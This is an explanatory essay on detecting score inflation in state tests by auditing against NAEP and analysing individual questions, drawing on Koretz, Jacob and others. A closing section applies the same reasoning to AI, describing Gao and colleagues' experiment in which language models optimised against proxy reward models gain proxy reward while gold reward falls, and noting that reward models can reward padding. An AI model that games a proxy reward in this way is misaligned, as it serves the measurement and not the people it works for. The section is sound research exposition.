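If a state lowers its pass mark, more students pass even if they have learned no more than before. One way to detect this is to map the mark onto the NAEP scale. Suppose that 60 per cent of a state's students pass its test and that 60 per cent of its NAEP sample score above 230. The state's mark is then equivalent to a NAEP score of 230. If 70 per cent pass two years later while the state's NAEP results stay the same, the equivalent score drops to about 220.

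*One Approach to Detecting the Invariance of Proficiency Standards Over Time* treats that drop as a sign that the state's standard has changed. But as reardon and colleagues point out, if neither the test nor the mark has changed, the same drop means that scores have risen faster on the state test than on NAEP. The percentages fit both explanations, and only the state's records can show whether the test or the mark changed.

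For their own comparison, reardon and colleagues used a database of test changes compiled from technical manuals, press releases, board meetings and discussions with state officials. They rechecked the records wherever the state and NAEP gains differed by more than 0.15 SD. To avoid finding changes just because they expected them, they mixed in cases with differences below 0.05 SD and reviewed them all without knowing which were which. They found a small number of real changes, all among the cases with the larger differences.

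Missing students are a smaller problem in recent data than they were in Kentucky in the 1990s. NCES now produces NAEP estimates that adjust for the students whom schools exclude, and the adjusted averages correlate with the ordinary ones at about 0.99. Reardon and colleagues used the adjusted estimates and dropped state results when fewer than 95 per cent of students had taken the test.

### Different content

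Richard Phelps, a researcher and longtime critic of score inflation studies, sees no reason why two tests should agree. He compared the primary-school mathematics standards of four states and found many topics that appeared in only one or two of them. For example, third-graders in Arizona had to find the median of a set of numbers, while those in North Carolina had to work out permutations and combinations. He asks why a child in Tennessee should do as well on Arizona's test as on Tennessee's.

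This explains well why scores on two tests differ in any one year. It explains a difference in gains only if students improved more on the state's topics than on NAEP's, perhaps because teachers moved time from NAEP's topics to the state's. Phelps thinks most Americans would be satisfied if third-graders had learned any one coherent mathematics curriculum. If he is right, a gap that comes from differences in content is not a defect in the state test. But an official who announces that "mathematics" has improved is still claiming more than the state test can support.

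Phelps also denies that state tests are samples. In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, he says that when he worked in test development, he and his colleagues wrote at least one question for every standard. But one question on adding two-digit numbers tests that standard in only one way. A student who has practised that kind of question may not be able to answer another kind.

Differences in content probably matter more in reading. Many states test "English language arts", which can include writing, whereas NAEP tests reading alone. In data from Thiessen and colleagues, state gains were about five times NAEP gains in reading and 1.6 times in mathematics. But in later data from reardon and colleagues, the average gap since 2009 has been about the same in both subjects, at 0.04 to 0.05 SD every two years. After allowing for measurement error, the correlation between states' gains on the two tests is about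 0.6 in mathematics and just under 0.4 in reading. Writing questions may partly explain the weaker correlation in reading, but they cannot explain the gap in mathematics, which is nearly as large as the gap in reading.

### Effort on a test that does not count

Phelps (2017), in *The “Teaching to the Test” Family of Fallacies*, argues that low-stakes test scores are too unreliable to audit anything, largely because students do not care about them. The usual reply, as in the Texas study, is that low effort does not distort the trend in scores if it stays constant over time.

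The reply fails if effort changes. Low effort could produce a gap of 0.05 SD in every two-year period only if students' effort on NAEP, relative to the state test, fell enough to lower their scores by another 0.05 SD each time. Such a steady decline is possible, but it would need evidence.

The reply can also fail when no student's effort changes. Nonpartisan Education Review's *beware of test scores masquerading as data* (2015) quotes Phelps as saying that effort varies differently in different demographic groups. Suppose that low effort lowers one group's average score by 0.1 SD and another's by 0.3 SD. If the second group's share of enrolment grows by five percentage points, low effort lowers the overall average by another 0.01 SD, which is too little to matter in most audits. But the measured difference between the two groups would be wrong by 0.2 SD every year, so NAEP's estimate of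 that difference is less secure than its estimate of how the difference has changed.

Students who guess at random on NAEP are a more serious problem, because their scores show no gain however much they have learned. If a fifth of students guess in both years, NAEP misses about a fifth of the true gain. But to explain one of the largest gaps, in reading among white fourth-graders in Texas, well over half of those students would have had to guess.

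Phelps raises a further doubt about the anonymous district that Koretz and colleagues studied. Students there scored about the same on the official test and on a parallel form that did not count. Most experiments find that motivation has a large effect on scores, so Phelps takes the result as a sign that the official test had no real stakes. A simpler explanation is that the pressure was on the schools, and third-graders had little reason to care about either form. Many state tests now also put the pressure on schools rather than students, and Phelps himself says that the tests required by federal law have no consequences for students. If so, students have about as little reason to try on the state test as on NAEP, though their teachers have a reason to encourage them on the state test.

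### Lax security as a rival explanation

Phelps concludes that lax security caused the score inflation Cannell reported in 1987, and that stakes played no part. Nearly all the tests in Cannell's reports had no formal stakes. A federal court had stopped Florida from denying diplomas on the basis of a commercial test that did not match what its schools taught, so states used commercial tests mainly for monitoring. Schools gave the tests themselves, teachers could often see the questions in advance, and many districts used the same questions year after year.

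He is right that Cannell's data are weak evidence about stakes, but they don't support his own explanation well either. When he analyzed 20 states, he found no significant relationship between security and inflation (p = 0.61). He calls this a poor test of the idea, because a state that ran several tests could choose which one to describe when Cannell asked about security. The strongest predictor of inflation was a low NAEP score, partly because he measured inflation by subtracting a state's standing on NAEP from its standing on the commercial test. If a state did badly on NAEP by chance, its commercial test scores would look inflated.

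The argument about security does little to weaken audits that use NAEP. Phelps classes NAEP as a secure test without inflation and acknowledges that outside staff administer it. If state scores rose because questions had leaked or because teachers had drilled students on a narrow range of content, the gain would not appear on NAEP. The gap would be real in either case, but the remedies would differ, because sealing test booklets prevents leaks but not narrow teaching.

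Phelps also doubts that coaching works well enough to matter. He cites Becker's review, which found in 21 published comparisons that coaching raised scores on the SAT, a college-entrance exam, by 0.09 SD in the verbal section and 0.16 SD in mathematics. Phelps calls this "virtually nothing". These gains may matter little to a college applicant, but they are two to three times the average gap that now opens between state tests and NAEP every two years.

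### A model of true and measured changes

The estimate of that gap comes from the 2026 working paper by reardon and colleagues. They paired changes on NAEP with changes on state tests for the same state, subject, grade and two-year period. The comparison covers reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8, across the 50 states and Washington, DC. Their main analysis includes 628 pairs from 2009 to 2024, 327 of them from 2015 or later. It omits 2019–22, which spans three years and includes the pandemic.

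Many potential pairs are missing because states keep replacing their tests. In 2013–15, when many states adopted new tests for the Common Core standards, only 17 per cent of state scales stayed comparable. In the other periods, between 55 and 78 per cent did.

The researchers did not use the states' own scales. They took the number of students in each proficiency category and worked out the average and spread of the bell curve that would produce those numbers. They then put the changes on both tests in SD units. In their model every measured change has two parts:

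measured NAEP change = N + error

measured state-test change = T + error

N and T are the true changes only in the sense that they are the changes each test would record if it had no error. For NAEP, that is roughly the change it would record if every student in the state had taken part. T can still consist largely of inflation, because coaching raises scores whether or not there is sampling error.

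The researchers use the published margins of error to work out how much of the variation between states is noise, and they treat the rest as variation in N and T. From this they estimate the average gap (the average of T minus N), the correlation between N and T, and the *reliability* of each test's trends, which is the share of the variation in measured changes that reflects true changes.

| Two-year changes | Since 2009 | Since 2015 |
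|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 628 | 327 |
| Average change on state tests | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| Average change on NAEP | +0.014 SD | −0.008 SD |
| Average gap | 0.045 SD | 0.049 SD |
| Reliability of NAEP trends | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| True correlation between N and T | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The average gap is a little over half the 0.08 SD found in the earlier studies. Since 2015, scores have mostly risen on state tests and fallen very slightly on NAEP. In 2011–13, however, scores on both rose by almost the same amount. During the pandemic period, which the main analysis omits, scores fell more on state tests (0.154 SD) than on NAEP (0.126 SD).

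More than half of the variation in NAEP's measured two-year trends since 2015 is noise. In 2022–24 the true changes varied so little between states that noise made up about five-sixths of the variation. State test trends are much more reliable because nearly every student takes the test. reardon and colleagues estimate their reliability at 0.99, which means that about 1% of the variation is noise.

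They regard that estimate as too high because it leaves out *linking error*. To put this year's test on the same scale as last year's, a state compares results on a set of questions that both tests share. A different set would give a slightly different answer, and testing more students does not reduce this error. An earlier study of a test with 44 shared questions suggests that linking adds a variance of about 0.004 over two years, equivalent to an error of about 0.06 SD. If all state tests had errors that large, the reliability of their trends since 2015 would drop to 0.48, and the estimated true correlation would rise from 0.61 to 0.87. Much of the apparent disagreement about which states improved might therefore come from imperfect links between one year's test and the next.

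Linking error does not explain the average gap, which stays at 0.048 SD under every assumption the researchers tried. Errors that raise some states' scores and lower others' mostly cancel out over hundreds of pairs, so only an error that usually favours the states could produce a lasting gap in one direction.

The researchers describe the gap but do not claim to know what caused it. It could come from score inflation or from teachers following state standards that put more weight on some topics than NAEP does. The researchers' statistical adjustments removed several artefacts from the comparison, but they have no data on what happened in classrooms.

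### Predicting NAEP from a state test

The same model can predict a state's NAEP change from its own test. The prediction starts from the average NAEP change and adds a fraction of the amount by which the state beat the average on state tests:

predicted N = average N + [Cov(N, T) / variance of measured T] × (measured T − average T)

With the figures since 2015, the fraction is about 0.22. Suppose a state announces a gain of 0.20 SD, which is 0.159 SD above the average of 0.041 SD. Multiplying 0.159 by 0.22 and adding the average NAEP change of −0.008 SD gives a predicted NAEP gain of about 0.03 SD. The other 0.17 SD can't simply be called inflation, because some of it may be linking error or real progress on topics that NAEP does not cover. Still, most of a large state gain usually does not appear on NAEP.

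Such predictions have a typical error of 0.025 SD, compared with 0.046 SD for NAEP's own measurement of the change. A biased test can predict true NAEP changes better than NAEP measures them mainly because those changes differ little between states, with an SD of about 0.03. Even guessing the national average for every state would be more accurate than using each state's own NAEP result.

The predictions could be useful in years without NAEP, but they can't replace an audit. They assume that the average gap and the relationship between the tests stay the same. If state scores suddenly became more inflated, the model would count part of the extra inflation as a real gain.

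### How large a gap NAEP can detect

Most people who ask about score inflation want to know about one state. An average gap of 0.05 SD is hard to see there, because the difference between the two changes varies so much from state to state. The variances that reardon and colleagues estimate for the period since 2015 give the spread of the true differences:

SD of (T − N) = √(0.00746 + 0.00101 − 2 × 0.00168) = √0.00511 ≈ 0.07

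The first two numbers are the variances of the true changes on state tests and on NAEP, and 0.00168 is their covariance. Adding NAEP's error of about 0.046 SD gives √(0.00511 + 0.046²), or about 0.085 SD, which is well above the gap itself.

If the differences follow a bell curve, NAEP will show the larger gain in about 28 per cent of comparisons, even though state tests show larger gains on average. Thiessen and colleagues found similar results. The state gain was no larger than the NAEP gain in 24 per cent of their cases in 2003–05 and in 42 per cent in 2005–07.

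A state's gap has to reach about 0.09 SD, twice NAEP's error, before chance in the NAEP sample becomes an unlikely explanation. Larger samples would lower this threshold, but they would not reduce the 0.07 SD spread in the true differences, which includes variation in content, in inflation and in the quality of the links between tests. So even a gap of 0.12 SD could come from drilling students, adopting a curriculum that suits the state's own test, or linking two years' tests badly.

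A growing gap is easier to detect over a longer period, provided that the state keeps the same test. If a gap grows by 0.05 SD every two years, it reaches 0.10 SD after four years, while NAEP's error in comparing two rounds stays about the same. The fourth-grade reading gaps in Texas in the 1990s were between 0.18 and 0.34 SD over four years, large enough to detect in a single state.

When the states are pooled, chance is not a credible explanation of the national pattern, even using the smaller gap. If all 327 pairs were independent, the standard error of the average would be 0.085/√327, or about 0.005 SD, and the gap would be ten times as large. The pairs are not fully independent, because each state contributes several. But even if they amounted to only 50 independent comparisons, the standard error would be 0.012 SD and the gap four times as large. The pooled average does not show which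 states' gains are inflated.

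## Finding inflation inside the test

Results on individual questions can sometimes show why gains on a state's test exceed those on NAEP, which average scores cannot do. If teachers have concentrated on certain topics or formats, students should improve more on questions that use them than on others. Researchers have searched old test results for this pattern, and in New York they also wrote new questions to reveal it.

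### A score as a weighted sum

*Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) is the source of the framework these studies use to analyze score gains. It treats a test as a bundle of *performance elements*, which include everything that affects a student's score. Most elements are skills, such as adding fractions, but coping with a particular question format is one too. Each element has a *test weight*, which is how strongly the score responds to performance on it, and an *inference weight*, which is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw about the student.

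If each set of weights adds up to one, then

test gain = Σ wᵢgᵢ

domain gain = Σ vᵢgᵢ

inflation = Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gain on element i, wᵢ is its test weight and vᵢ is its inference weight. Scores become inflated when gains fall mostly on elements that the test weights more heavily than the domain does.

Suppose four skills matter equally, the test covers only two of them, and teachers have moved time from the untested skills to the tested ones.

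| Skill | Inference weight | Test weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.4 |
| Percentages | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.4 |
| Geometry | 0.25 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Graphs | 0.25 | 0 | −0.1 |

The test gain is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40. The domain gain is 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 0.15, so inflation is 0.25. Students did improve at fractions and percentages, and the test measures both correctly. If geometry and graphs had stayed level instead of falling, inflation would still be 0.20. If all four skills had risen by 0.15, there would be no inflation, even though half the domain is untested.

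The size of the gap also depends on the audit test's own weights. In this example, an audit test of percentages and geometry would show a gain of 0.15, equal to the domain gain. A test of geometry and graphs would show a loss of 0.10, and the resulting gap of 0.50 would be twice the true inflation. A test of fractions and percentages would show no gap.

The inference weights are the hardest part to determine, because nobody publishes them. If its own standards set the weights, a state could declare that only fractions and percentages matter, and by that standard its scores would not be inflated. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, replies with the example of an employer near Washington who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia, and expects the same mathematics from all of them even though the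 three places had different official standards. This is a good argument against treating a state's standards as the whole domain, though it doesn't settle how much geometry should count.

The framework also explains why ordinary checks on a test can miss severe inflation. Test makers usually collect their evidence before schools come under pressure to raise scores, and much of it consists of correlations with other tests. If preparation adds the same amount to every student's score, the ranking of students doesn't change and neither do the correlations. Koretz and Barron found stable correlations in Kentucky while scores were badly inflated. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), the accountability chapter of the field's current handbook, acknowledges that evidence from low-stakes conditions is inadequate for tests used in accountability.

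### Which teaching responses produce real gains

Of the seven kinds of test preparation, working harder, teaching more and working more effectively generally produce real gains, although the extra time may come from another subject. If a school moves an hour a week from science to mathematics, its mathematics scores do not overstate how much mathematics students know. Students learn less science, but a mathematics test does not measure that loss.

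Moving teaching time within a subject is useful if teachers drop only trivial material, but in the four-skill example the neglected half of the domain matters. A similar problem arises in employment, where a firm that pays for the measurable part of a job may get less of the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom published the standard economic analysis in 1991, and both Koretz and the economist Brian Jacob cite it.

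Coaching mostly improves performance on elements with an inference weight of zero. If familiarity with a question format carries a fifth of a test's weight, and drilling raises performance on that element by 0.5, the score rises by 0.10 with no gain in the domain. Similarly, a reward model that scores long answers higher rewards padding. Coaching has a legitimate use when a format is so unfamiliar that students would otherwise score below their real ability.

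It can also distort the measurement of a single skill. Pythagoras' theorem relates the three sides of a right-angled triangle, and test writers like to use triangles whose sides are whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests suggested memorising the most common sets. A student who does so will answer those questions correctly but may be unable to solve problems with other side lengths.

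No choice of weights prevents cheating. In Chicago, Jacob and Steven Levitt found that classroom cheating increased substantially after the district attached high stakes to its test. According to Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, the increase in cheating could explain only an extremely small part of the rise in Chicago's scores, so large gains need another explanation even in a district with proven cheating.

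### How predictable tests are

Reallocation and coaching work only if teachers can guess what next year's test will contain. Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz examined how easy it was to guess the content of the mathematics tests that New York and Massachusetts gave from 2006 to 2008. Over those three years, the eighth-grade tests covered 58 per cent of the official standards in New York and 90 per cent in Massachusetts. Some standards also counted for far more than others. New York tested one eighth-grade algebra standard, on angles, six times in four years and never tested another, on representing numerical information in different ways. Koretz notes that nothing in the state's curriculum document indicated that either was more important.

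Questions on the same standard were often alike too. One of New York's most frequently tested standards required eighth-graders to apply percentages to taxes, discounts, interest and so on. Over five years, 11 of the 12 questions on it gave an amount and a percentage, and students only had to multiply them and perhaps add or subtract the result. In a question on another standard, students could pick the right answer by matching the words "measure" and "mass" with "scale" in the answer.

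Seventh-graders had to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3.2 × 10⁵. Five questions tested this skill over four years, and four of them listed four numbers and asked for the largest. Students could answer these without understanding exponents by picking the number with the largest exponent and, if two tied, the one with the larger number in front. New York released every question after using it once, so anyone could find these patterns.

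Test makers repeat themselves because reworking an old question is cheaper than writing a new one, and because unexpected questions bring protests from parents and teachers. Similar questions also reduce the noise in comparisons between years. Koretz objects that when the stakes are high, this repetition makes the comparisons more precise but also biases them.

Jennings and Bearak (2014) looked for the effect of this predictability on scores. Every question belongs to a standard, and researchers can look up how heavily that standard counted in earlier years. If teachers follow the pattern of past tests, students should gain most on the standards that used to count most. Koretz reports that Jennings and Bearak found this.

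The result fits score inflation, but it would also appear if teachers rightly emphasised the most frequently tested standards because those were the most important. The method also cannot measure standards that never appear on the test. In the example with four skills, every question is about fractions or percentages and shows the same gain of 0.4. A researcher who had only those questions would find nothing unusual, although more than half of the reported gain is inflation.

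### Reused and new questions in Kentucky

In their study of Kentucky, Koretz and Barron compared students' performance on reused and new test questions. If teachers remember old questions and drill students on them, students should do better on those than on new questions of equal difficulty. This comparison doesn't require a second test. The same students answer both kinds of question on the same occasion, so changes in enrolment or general effort are unlikely to explain a difference.

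The problem is knowing whether the new questions are as hard as the reused ones. States judge this from the reused questions, which also link one year's scale to the next. Suppose that students know no more than last year's students did, but drilling has raised the share who answer the reused questions correctly from 50 to 60 per cent. On new questions of the same difficulty, 50 per cent succeed. The state's statisticians mistake the improvement on the reused questions for learning, so they attribute the lower score on the new questions to greater difficulty, when it is really evidence of inflation. When they adjust for that supposed difficulty, they build the inflation into the official scale.

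To check the reused questions, statisticians plot each one's difficulty in the two years, draw a line through the points and usually discard any question far from the line. This catches a single leaked question, but if preparation has made most of the reused questions easier, the whole line shifts and none of them stands out.

Koretz concludes that scores on reused questions in Kentucky had become inflated. This linking method relies on those questions alone to measure whether the state as a whole has improved, so the average cannot be inflated unless scores on them are. In fourth-grade reading, state scores rose by about three-quarters of an SD in two years. A difference in content is a weaker explanation for the gap with NAEP there, because the legislature had required the state tests to reflect NAEP's frameworks.

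Researchers can partly avoid the problem of unknown difficulty by comparing schools. All schools answer the same new questions, so a school that drilled old ones should show a larger drop in performance from old questions to new ones. A small drop does not rule out inflation, though, because new questions in the usual style cannot reveal coaching on a recurring pattern. The parallel form in the anonymous district had the same limitation.

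A related method uses *differential item functioning* (DIF), which occurs when two groups with the same overall proficiency have different chances of answering a question correctly. Test makers normally use it to find questions that are unfair to one group. In *Using IRT DIF methods to evaluate the validity of score gains* (2005), Koretz and McCaffrey explored whether changes in DIF over time could help validate score gains. They studied eighth-grade mathematics questions on NAEP from 1990 to 2000, comparing each of five high-gain and five low-gain states with all the other participating states. This method can locate uneven gains, but if researchers match students by total score, it cannot detect inflation that affects all questions equally, because that inflation raises the totals too.

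### Chicago: the same questions before and after

In 1996 Chicago began attaching consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial test it had used for many years. Students in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. The city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their students met national norms in reading. In the first full year, nearly half the third-graders subject to the policy had to attend summer school, and 71 elementary schools were on probation.

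Scores on the city test rose sharply, by more than Chicago's earlier trend would have predicted. Scores did not rise comparably on the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, a state test that did not affect promotion or probation. Jacob then examined the city test question by question. Chicago had given the same version in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so he could compare students' answers to identical questions before and after the policy.

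In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic-skills questions and 1.7 points on more complex ones. The gain was 5.7 points for calculations with fractions and 3.5 points for whole-number calculations. Students improved little or not at all on measurement, multi-step word problems, and interpreting charts and tables. The largest gains were mostly on skills that are easy to teach and that appeared more often on the city test than on the state test. Probability and statistics were an exception to this pattern, also showing relatively large gains.

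The difference between 3.9 and 1.7 points would produce little inflation by itself. If basic skills made up two-thirds of the test but only half of the domain, the gain would be 3.2 points on the test and 2.8 points in the domain. Uneven gains across these two categories therefore explain only a small part of why the state test showed no jump. Preparation that helped with both kinds of question, or extra effort, could explain more.

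Jacob found several signs that students were trying harder. Before the policy, about 20 per cent of students left reading questions blank and nearly 38 per cent left mathematics questions blank, although wrong answers carried no penalty. By 1998 students were answering between 1 and 1.5 per cent more of the questions. The share of correct answers among the questions they attempted rose by 4 to 5 percentage points, whereas it should have stayed the same or fallen if they had only been guessing more often. In reading, students improved most on questions near the end of the test, even after Jacob allowed for difficulty, which suggests that they were concentrating for longer.

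Reading gains were about equal across types of question. Jacob suggests that schools may find it harder to teach reading one test skill at a time, or that children learn more of it outside school. Similar gains across question types don't prove that students read better, because greater effort or coaching that helped with every type of question could also have produced them.

The comparison with the state test has its own weakness, because earlier state scores may also have been inflated. Until the mid-1990s, the state test was the one that mattered to Chicago's schools. Newspapers ranked schools by it, and from 1995 Illinois used it to put weak schools on a watch list. Some teachers may have stopped preparing for it as the city test became more important. In the schools with the highest earlier reading scores, state results fell by roughly 0.14 SD in reading and 0.13 SD in mathematics after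 the policy began. Part of that fall may be earlier inflation disappearing, and if so, the state test understates what students learned.

Jacob attributes the gains on the city test mainly to test-specific skills and student effort. The evidence broadly supports this, but it cannot show exactly how much each contributed. It also does not show that the improvement in arithmetic was fake, and anyone who values calculating with fractions has reason to welcome that improvement.

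### Texas: similar questions on two tests

Klein and his colleagues found much larger gains on the Texas state test than on NAEP but could not identify the cause. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, reexamined the 1990s Texas results using data on individual questions from both tests. He still needed NAEP, but the question-level data let him examine whether the gap came from the kinds of questions on each test.

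Some NAEP questions require written answers, while others require or permit calculators, rulers or protractors. Texas students still lagged on NAEP after researchers took these features into account, so the features alone don't explain the gap. Other differences in skills and format explained the larger gains on the state test among fourth-graders, but not among eighth-graders.

We would expect the fourth-grade result if teachers concentrated on the skills and formats of the state test. It narrows down where the gap arose, but whether the gap counts as inflation still depends on how much the other skills matter. In eighth grade, the cause must be something that Jacob's skill and format categories did not capture. It could be coaching on finer details, since a category such as "percentages" would hide the repeated patterns in New York's questions. Cheating and changes in effort are also possible.

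Question-level results show where scores rose but not what teachers did. Researchers can ask teachers, but general questions about "test preparation" invite vague answers. In a pilot study, *Teachers' responses to high-stakes testing and the validity of gains* (2003), Koretz and Hamilton tried several kinds of survey question. The most promising kind showed teachers actual questions from the high-stakes test and from other tests. Teachers' answers could help explain a pattern in the scores, though teachers may still not want to admit to coaching.

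### Audit questions inside the operational test

Researchers who search old tests are limited to the variety the test makers happened to include. Koretz and Béguin (2010) proposed adding variety deliberately, through a *self-monitoring assessment*. Most of the test stays as it is, but some questions cover the same important material while avoiding the usual patterns. For New York's standard on percentages, such an audit question might give the old and new prices and ask for the percentage change. A student who understands percentages should be able to answer it, but one who has only learned to multiply the two numbers in the question will not.

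If students do worse on audit questions than on ordinary ones in a single year, the audit questions may simply be harder. Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless found in 2004 that people generally did better on close variants of a question than on questions with similar content but a less similar presentation. Researchers therefore need the gap from an earlier year as a baseline. Suppose that students answer 60 per cent of ordinary questions and 50 per cent of audit questions correctly in the first year, and 70 and 53 per cent in the fifth. Ordinary questions have gained 10 points and audit questions 3, so about 7 points of the gain look like inflation. A real study would apply the same reasoning after putting the results on a common scale.

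This works only if the audit questions are in the test from the start, when perhaps nobody knows which patterns teachers will exploit. Koretz thinks some of these patterns may become visible only after two or three rounds of a test. Audit questions written then have no baseline, and putting them on the original scale would mean relying on linking questions that are probably already inflated. Researchers can then only compare schools. If students score 17 points higher on ordinary questions than on audit questions in one school and 12 points higher in another, scores in the first school are probably inflated by about 5 points more, but researchers can't tell how inflated they are in the second.

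New York's education department let researchers try the idea there. The trials were part of a five-year project with $1.56 million in federal funding, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011). Koretz led the project, so he was testing a method he had co-invented. He and his colleagues ran three pilot studies.

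Koretz cautiously reports that early results suggested audit questions could detect some inflation and show that it varied between categories of schools. This is useful because NAEP has no results for schools. But a test has room for only a few audit questions, so the estimate for one school may be too unreliable to use. He also considered it unresolved how different audit questions should be from ordinary ones. Coaching also works on an audit question that is too similar, while a low score on one that is too different may mean only that it tests something else.

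### What happens when teachers recognise the audit questions

If audit questions count towards the score on a high-stakes test, teachers have a reason to prepare students for them, and unusual questions are easy to remember. Suppose that, in the earlier example, teachers learn to coach the new style and the share of correct audit answers rises from 53 to 60 per cent. The share of correct answers has now risen by 10 points since the first year on both kinds of question. Measured inflation therefore falls from 7 points to zero, although students know no more than before.

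Keeping the questions secret delays coaching but does not prevent it, because teachers only need to recognise the type of question. Replacing the questions regularly is safer, but each new set has no baseline. Leaving them out of the score would weaken the incentive to coach, but students who could tell which questions did not count might stop trying on them.

The economist Derek Neal has proposed using separate tests to judge teachers and to track students' progress. Schools would use the first test only to judge teachers, varying its content and formats from year to year without linking the results over time. The second would be a conventional test with no consequences for teachers. Koretz objects that testing time would roughly double and that students might not try on a test that counts only for their teachers. The two tests would also have to cover similar material, and the more alike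 they were, the less separating them would achieve.

With enough variety in the questions, preparing for the test need not be a problem. Eric Hanushek, another economist, suggested in 2009 that a state could build a very large bank of questions covering the whole subject, draw each student's test from it at random, and even publish the bank in advance. Memorising thousands of varied questions would be harder than learning the mathematics, so teaching to the test would mean teaching the subject. Results would be noisier, with the rankings of students and schools shifting more from year to year. Koretz accepts the extra noise, since he thinks conventional scores are steady partly because the tests keep testing the same narrow sample.

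## The proxy–gold experiment on reward models

School audits rely on whatever second test exists, and researchers cannot decide how hard teachers push to raise scores on the first. In an experiment released in October 2022, Gao and colleagues created their own reference measure, chose how much to optimise against the proxy, and could score the results as often as they liked. The models they used, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, are small and weak by today's standards, but later researchers have kept the experiment's design and tested its formulas on newer models.

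### Why not ask people?

Human judgement is the obvious reference measure for a model meant to give people what they want. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had already used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained several language models to summarise Reddit posts, optimising each to a different degree against the same reward model. Paid labellers then compared the models' summaries with ones the posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' approval fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries with higher rewards were the ones the labellers liked less.

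That experiment produced one curve for one reward model, and such curves take a lot of human work to produce. The project's training data took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People also disagree about summaries. Labellers agreed with the researchers in 77 per cent of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other in 73 per cent.

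With this much disagreement, telling two similar models apart takes many judgements. Suppose that labellers prefer one model's summaries to the authors' own 60 per cent of the time, and another model's 62 per cent. A researcher needs about 4,800 judgements of each model before the difference is twice its standard error. A curve with ten points would need about 48,000 judgements, roughly three-quarters of the number of comparisons in the whole dataset. Gao and colleagues wanted separate curves for many sizes of reward model and many amounts of training data, so they replaced the labellers with a model.

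### The design, step by step

The size of a model is usually given as its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave them 100,000 labelled comparisons, of which they set aside 10 per cent for checking.
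3. They trained proxy reward models of different sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining comparisons.
4. They optimised a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one of the proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
5. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model and repeated this for different amounts of optimisation.

Any information that the language model received about the gold reward came through the proxy, which had learned only from the labelled pairs.

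The gold model came from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions. It had learned from people's comparisons, but in this experiment its scores count as correct by definition, even where people would disagree with them. The prompts also came from InstructGPT and covered a broad range of tasks. Before the experiment, the researchers had trained each language model on answers written by people, so it could already follow instructions to some degree.

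The gold model's labels are more consistent than human ones. If it scores two answers 0.51 and 0.50, the first always wins, whereas people would split almost evenly. Gao and colleagues also tried choosing winners at random, with probabilities based on the gold scores, but this made the results noisier.

Using a model as the judge also made it cheap to study many values of n. Suppose that the language model has written four answers to a prompt, and that g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄ are their gold rewards, in order from the highest proxy reward to the lowest. There are six ways to pick two of the four. The top answer wins in three of the pairs, the next in two and the third in one, so the average gold reward for best-of-2 is

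(3g₁ + 2g₂ + g₃)/6

The same four answers also give results for best-of-3 and best-of-4. OpenAI's earlier blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains this method, which uses samples more efficiently than running best-of-n repeatedly for each n. The method requires a gold score for nearly every answer in the pool. A model can easily provide these scores, but labellers couldn't feasibly do so for a pool of tens of thousands of answers per prompt.

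### Putting proxy and gold on one scale

The starting language model's answers have an average gold score of zero, and the gold scores have a variance of one. A gold reward of 1.0 therefore means that the answers score one standard deviation (SD) above the starting model's average, much like a test gain in SD units.

The researchers also had to rescale the proxies' scores, because the training labels recorded only which answer won, not by how much. A two-point difference on a proxy might therefore correspond to a one-point difference on the gold model. For the comparisons they had set aside, the researchers used the gold scores to calculate the probability that each answer was better. They then multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that brought its predicted probabilities closest to these. If a proxy's differences were typically twice as large as they should have been, the constant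 would be about 0.5.

The researchers made the correction after the experiments were over. It doesn't change which answer best-of-n selects, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the highest score the highest. They thought it was unlikely to have mattered for reinforcement learning either.

### Measuring the amount of optimisation

The formulas use the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model:

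d = √KL

When a model changes slightly, doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL divergence. The square root, *d*, therefore grows in proportion to the change, as a distance would.

To derive the best-of-n formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, let u be the share of all the starting model's answers that the proxy scores lower than a given answer. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The best of n answers tends to have a high u, and its probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times that of an ordinary answer. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers:

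KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

The derivation assumes that the language model never writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In their example of a model with two equally likely answers, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when repeats are unlikely among the n answers, which is a safer assumption for long answers than for one-word ones.

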